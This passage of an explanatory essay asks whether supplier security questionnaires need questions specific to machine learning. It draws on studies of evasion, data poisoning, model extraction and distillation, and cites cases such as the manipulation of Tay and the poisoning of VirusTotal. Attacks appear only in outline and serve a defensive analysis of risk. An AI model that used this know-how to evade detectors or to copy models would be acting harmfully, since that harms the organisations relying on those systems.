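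Bezombes and colleagues also worry about duplication. They cite a survey that identified more than 250 documents on AI standards, and they found "very little consistency" among the organisations producing them. If cybersecurity committees and AI committees each write a standard on robustness, the two could conflict, and a supplier might meet one but not the other.

Every extra form also takes suppliers time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) calls questionnaires a "huge burden" that often keeps sellers from more valuable security work, though the Alliance publishes two of them itself. The UK defence questionnaire and the AI-CAIQ together have more than 660 questions, so at five minutes each, a supplier would need about 55 hours to complete both. Adding a dozen machine-learning questions to the defence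 questionnaire would lengthen it by one hour.

According to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), there is abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and security staff have therefore not prioritised the defences that researchers propose. A gradient shows how the model's output responds to a small change in each feature. The attacker who shifted 30 features of a payment by 0.1, each in the most useful direction, was using the gradient.

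When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or in which anyone had computed a gradient.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose deep-learning software detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found techniques known for decades.

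A 2021 competition provided similar evidence. Participants had to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, without seeing how it worked. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. A fraudster who knows which payments look ordinary may likewise have little need for an algorithm to avoid detection.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for software that detects network intruders. It argues that outsiders normally can't see such a model's gradients or send it test queries, so the practical attacks are changes made blindly. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the claim that nobody has documented a real gradient-based attack on these systems, so it doesn't add a new count of incidents.

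### Simple attacks can still exploit machine learning

This evidence is a good reason not to spend heavily on defences against the most mathematical attacks, but a much weaker reason to leave machine learning out of a questionnaire, because even a simple attack can depend on the model having learned from data.

Nobody computed a gradient to make the phishing pages, for example, but the detector was uncertain about most of them because they differed from its training examples. A conventional question about patches or passwords wouldn't reveal that weakness. The shopkeeper's campaign of false disputes doesn't require any mathematics either.

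Apruzzese and colleagues want threat analyses to cover the whole system around a model and the resources an attacker needs, including working time as well as queries. They describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks on a large scale, and few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. An attacker has to get past every layer, so testing only the final model could exaggerate the danger.

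In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues make the same criticism of academic research, which often studies a model in isolation although companies use it as part of a larger pipeline.

This affects how the bank should word a question. "Is your model robust against adversarial examples?" covers only the classifier and one family of attacks. "How could someone get a fraudulent payment past all your checks?" would also cover a stolen password, a payment just below a manual limit, or a type of fraud missing from the training data. But the second question, like any open question, would need a few examples for people who have never heard of evasion.

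### The case for separate questions

People who favour specific questions argue that practitioners learn mostly what somebody requires of them. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, participants said they studied new subjects because they had to for a project, an employer or a degree. Those requirements almost never included attacks on machine learning. One participant had obtained security certificates only because large clients wanted them, and would have had a reason to learn about poisoning if clients had also asked about it.

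Mink and colleagues also argue that generic security measures are not enough against some attacks. One participant managed data science at a bank whose clients could send inputs to models that predicted things like property prices and credit scores. Asked about attacks on machine learning, the manager said "I think we are covered", because the security team would be the first line of defence. But the clients already had permission to use the models, and the researchers point out that a dishonest one could extract data through queries unless the bank had defences designed to prevent this.

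Another participant, an engineer at a company that offered its models through an online interface, thought attackers could use adversarial examples only after breaking into the company's internal systems, but they could probably have created them through the interface. Both participants could have answered "yes" in good faith if asked generally whether they had considered the risks. A specific question, such as "What could a customer learn or change by sending many queries?", would at least have pointed them to the right part of the system.

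Responsibility for defending the models was another problem. Some participants in Mink and colleagues' study said it belonged to the IT department, the security programmers or the web developers. Several data scientists didn't know how other teams collected or checked the data. A form that requires a named person for each answer could expose these gaps, which a single signature from the security department could hide.

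Standards for ordinary software may not help non-specialists, because the standards don't use the vocabulary of machine-learning security. Bezombes and colleagues acknowledge that a standard measure against data manipulation wouldn't be described as also working against poisoning. The people who most need help can't make that connection, because it takes a specialist who already knows both terms. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* blames inadequate standards and organisations' lack of awareness for leaving security largely dependent on what individual practitioners know.

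Grosse and colleagues found that participants who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them, and that the risk participants expected was statistically related to the number of protective measures their organisations had. A question that makes people reconsider the risk might therefore lead to more protection, but this evidence is indirect. The relationship could also run the other way, for instance if an organisation's safety plans made its staff think about attacks.

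The two sides are closer than the slogan "AI is software" suggests. Bezombes and colleagues list several things that guidance on old standards can't fix:

- Certification under ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 applies to an organisation, so somebody still has to analyse the particular system.
- Existing standards don't fully cover where data and model components came from and how they changed.
- They also lack suitable measurements and tests for models that will always make some errors.
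- Some defences weren't mature enough to standardise in 2023.

Bezombes and colleagues consider systems that keep learning while in use easy to poison, because new data is very hard to check in real time. The bank is better off because it retrains its classifier weekly, which leaves a few days to look for false disputes. But no guide to ordinary software would include that check.

On the other side, *Adversarial Machine Learning* proposed to amend Microsoft's existing process for developing secure software rather than replace it. For example, it suggested adding attacks on machine learning to a catalogue that security analysts already used for conventional attacks. Both sides therefore accept some new content, and they differ mainly about whether to put it in the old documents or in new ones. The bank could get the same answers from its suppliers either way.

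### How many incidents involved machine learning?

Grosse and colleagues asked 139 participants whether anyone had ever circumvented one of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes.

| What the participant described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Conventional attack, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
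| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five participants (3.6%) clearly described an attack that depended on machine learning, which supports the view that ordinary weaknesses cause most trouble. But those five made up a third of the 15 replies that the researchers could classify, and another nine replies were too vague to classify.

Two of these five replies are uncertain because they concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Excluding those two leaves three attacks on machine learning, while adding all nine unclear replies to the original five gives 14. Such attacks could therefore account for anywhere from an eighth to about 58% of the 24 cases. This range does not account for whether the participants were typical.

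Two of the attacks participants described required no advanced mathematics. One was a poisoning case close to the bank's situation. A partner company's employees labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation, and either delayed the work or sabotaged it. They had permission to enter labels, so access control and encryption wouldn't have stopped them. In the other case, described by a different participant, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked.

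Mink and colleagues cite more prominent cases. Attackers poisoned VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that it classified harmless files as malicious. Others deceived the facial recognition used by the Chinese financial company Ant Group and impersonated victims. Users also manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into posting discriminatory messages on Twitter. These cases show that attacks on machine learning happen outside laboratories, but a list of examples can't show how common such attacks are compared with ordinary break-ins.

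Some recent incidents involve both conventional and machine-learning-specific threats. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, operators allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts, a conventional security problem, to copy a model's abilities from its answers, a threat specific to machine learning. If an analyst can give such an incident only one label, the count in each category depends on whether she classifies it by how the attackers got in or by what they took. A bank that wants to prevent such a campaign needs to ask about both fraudulent accounts and model copying.

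Under-reporting probably affects the two kinds of attack differently. A ransomware gang demands payment, so the victim knows about the attack, whereas a poisoned model's errors may look like ordinary poor performance. Suppose 100 banks suffer a break-in and another 100 suffer poisoning, and 60 of the first group notice but only 10 of the second. Poisoning would make up half of the attacks but only 10 of the 70 known incidents, or 14%. These detection rates are invented, but none of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored their models for attacks, so a low rate for poisoning is plausible.

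People can also report attacks that didn't happen. One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues described something "kind of like a poisoning attack" that had made a malware detector worse. The cause was a badly configured filter and one malware family that was very common in the training data. Without an investigation, somebody might have recorded it as poisoning.

Incident counts therefore can't show whether machine-learning attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues are similarly cautious about the claim in their paper's title. They end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

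### Do the answers predict security?

The new questions can help the bank choose a supplier only if well-protected suppliers answer them differently from poorly protected ones.

In a hypothetical group of 100 suppliers, half are poorly protected, with models that a customer could copy in a day. The bank asks, "Do you protect your model against extraction?" Of the 50 well-protected suppliers, 48 answer "yes", but so do 45 of the 50 poorly protected ones, because they have some kind of query limit. Of the 93 suppliers that answered "yes", 45 (48%) are therefore poorly protected, and the bank would have done almost as well by choosing at random. If only ten of the poorly protected suppliers had answered "yes", they would have made up 10 of 58 "yes" answers (17%), and the question would have been worth asking.

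To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to collect suppliers' answers and then attack their models. No published study appears to have done this for machine learning, and the evidence on conventional questionnaires is also thin. Security Magazine reports a study by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute in which 85% of security professionals said they didn't believe vendors' answers, though their distrust doesn't prove that the answers are wrong. RiskRecon and Cyentia also claim that technical data on a company predicts its risk 22 times better than traditional assessments do, but RiskRecon has an interest in that result because it sells security ratings based on technical data. Even so, they don't call for abolishing questionnaires.

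Ordinary computer users' self-reports seem unreliable. Researchers recorded the behaviour of 122 people for six weeks and compared it with their survey answers. Only a few kinds of behaviour matched the answers at all, mostly specific actions that people have to take regularly. A supplier's security department should know its own systems better than a home user does, but its answers help win contracts, so it has a reason to be optimistic.

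Honest respondents can also be wrong. Towards the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues gave participants a definition of attacks on machine learning, with several examples. Several participants still misunderstood what an attacker would need or which defences would work, and only a detailed discussion cleared this up. A supplier filling in a questionnaire gets a definition at best, without the discussion.

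Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack in their survey as a trap, in which training data supposedly deletes a model that doesn't exist yet. Participants rated it as significantly less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most were paying attention, though some still reported high concern about it. Others gave conventional security answers to questions about real attacks. One considered evasion irrelevant partly because the organisation used access controls and encryption. Five replies about evasion referred to training data, although evasion concerns the inputs to a finished model.

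Such replies were visible only because the survey asked for reasons. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given 14 times, was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. This is a good reason for a hospital that collects all its own measurements, but not for the bank, whose customers supply labels. On a yes-or-no form, both would tick "not applicable".

Many of the questions also concern matters of degree. One participant in the study by Mink and colleagues described "extensive testing" in which coworkers tried to break a model with any input they could think of. That team could truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it tests its models against unusual inputs, but this kind of manual testing is unlikely to find a carefully designed attack. A supplier that hires specialists to attack its model for a month would give the same answer.

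The best evidence that a structured security process can work comes from conventional software. In 2002, after a computer worm exploited a programming error in its products, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws. It then built up a set of secure development practices. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Other changes between the versions may have contributed, and the figures come from a paper by Microsoft staff. More importantly, the practices included finding and fixing flaws in the code, not only answering questions about them.

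The bank could run a small trial by asking five suppliers how many queries someone would need to copy their models, then, with their permission, paying a tester to try. If a supplier answers "at least 100,000" and the tester needs 2,000, the bank has learned that the model is easier to copy than the supplier said and that the supplier's other answers may be unreliable. Five suppliers are too few to show whether questionnaires work in general, but several banks could combine their results if they used the same questions and test.
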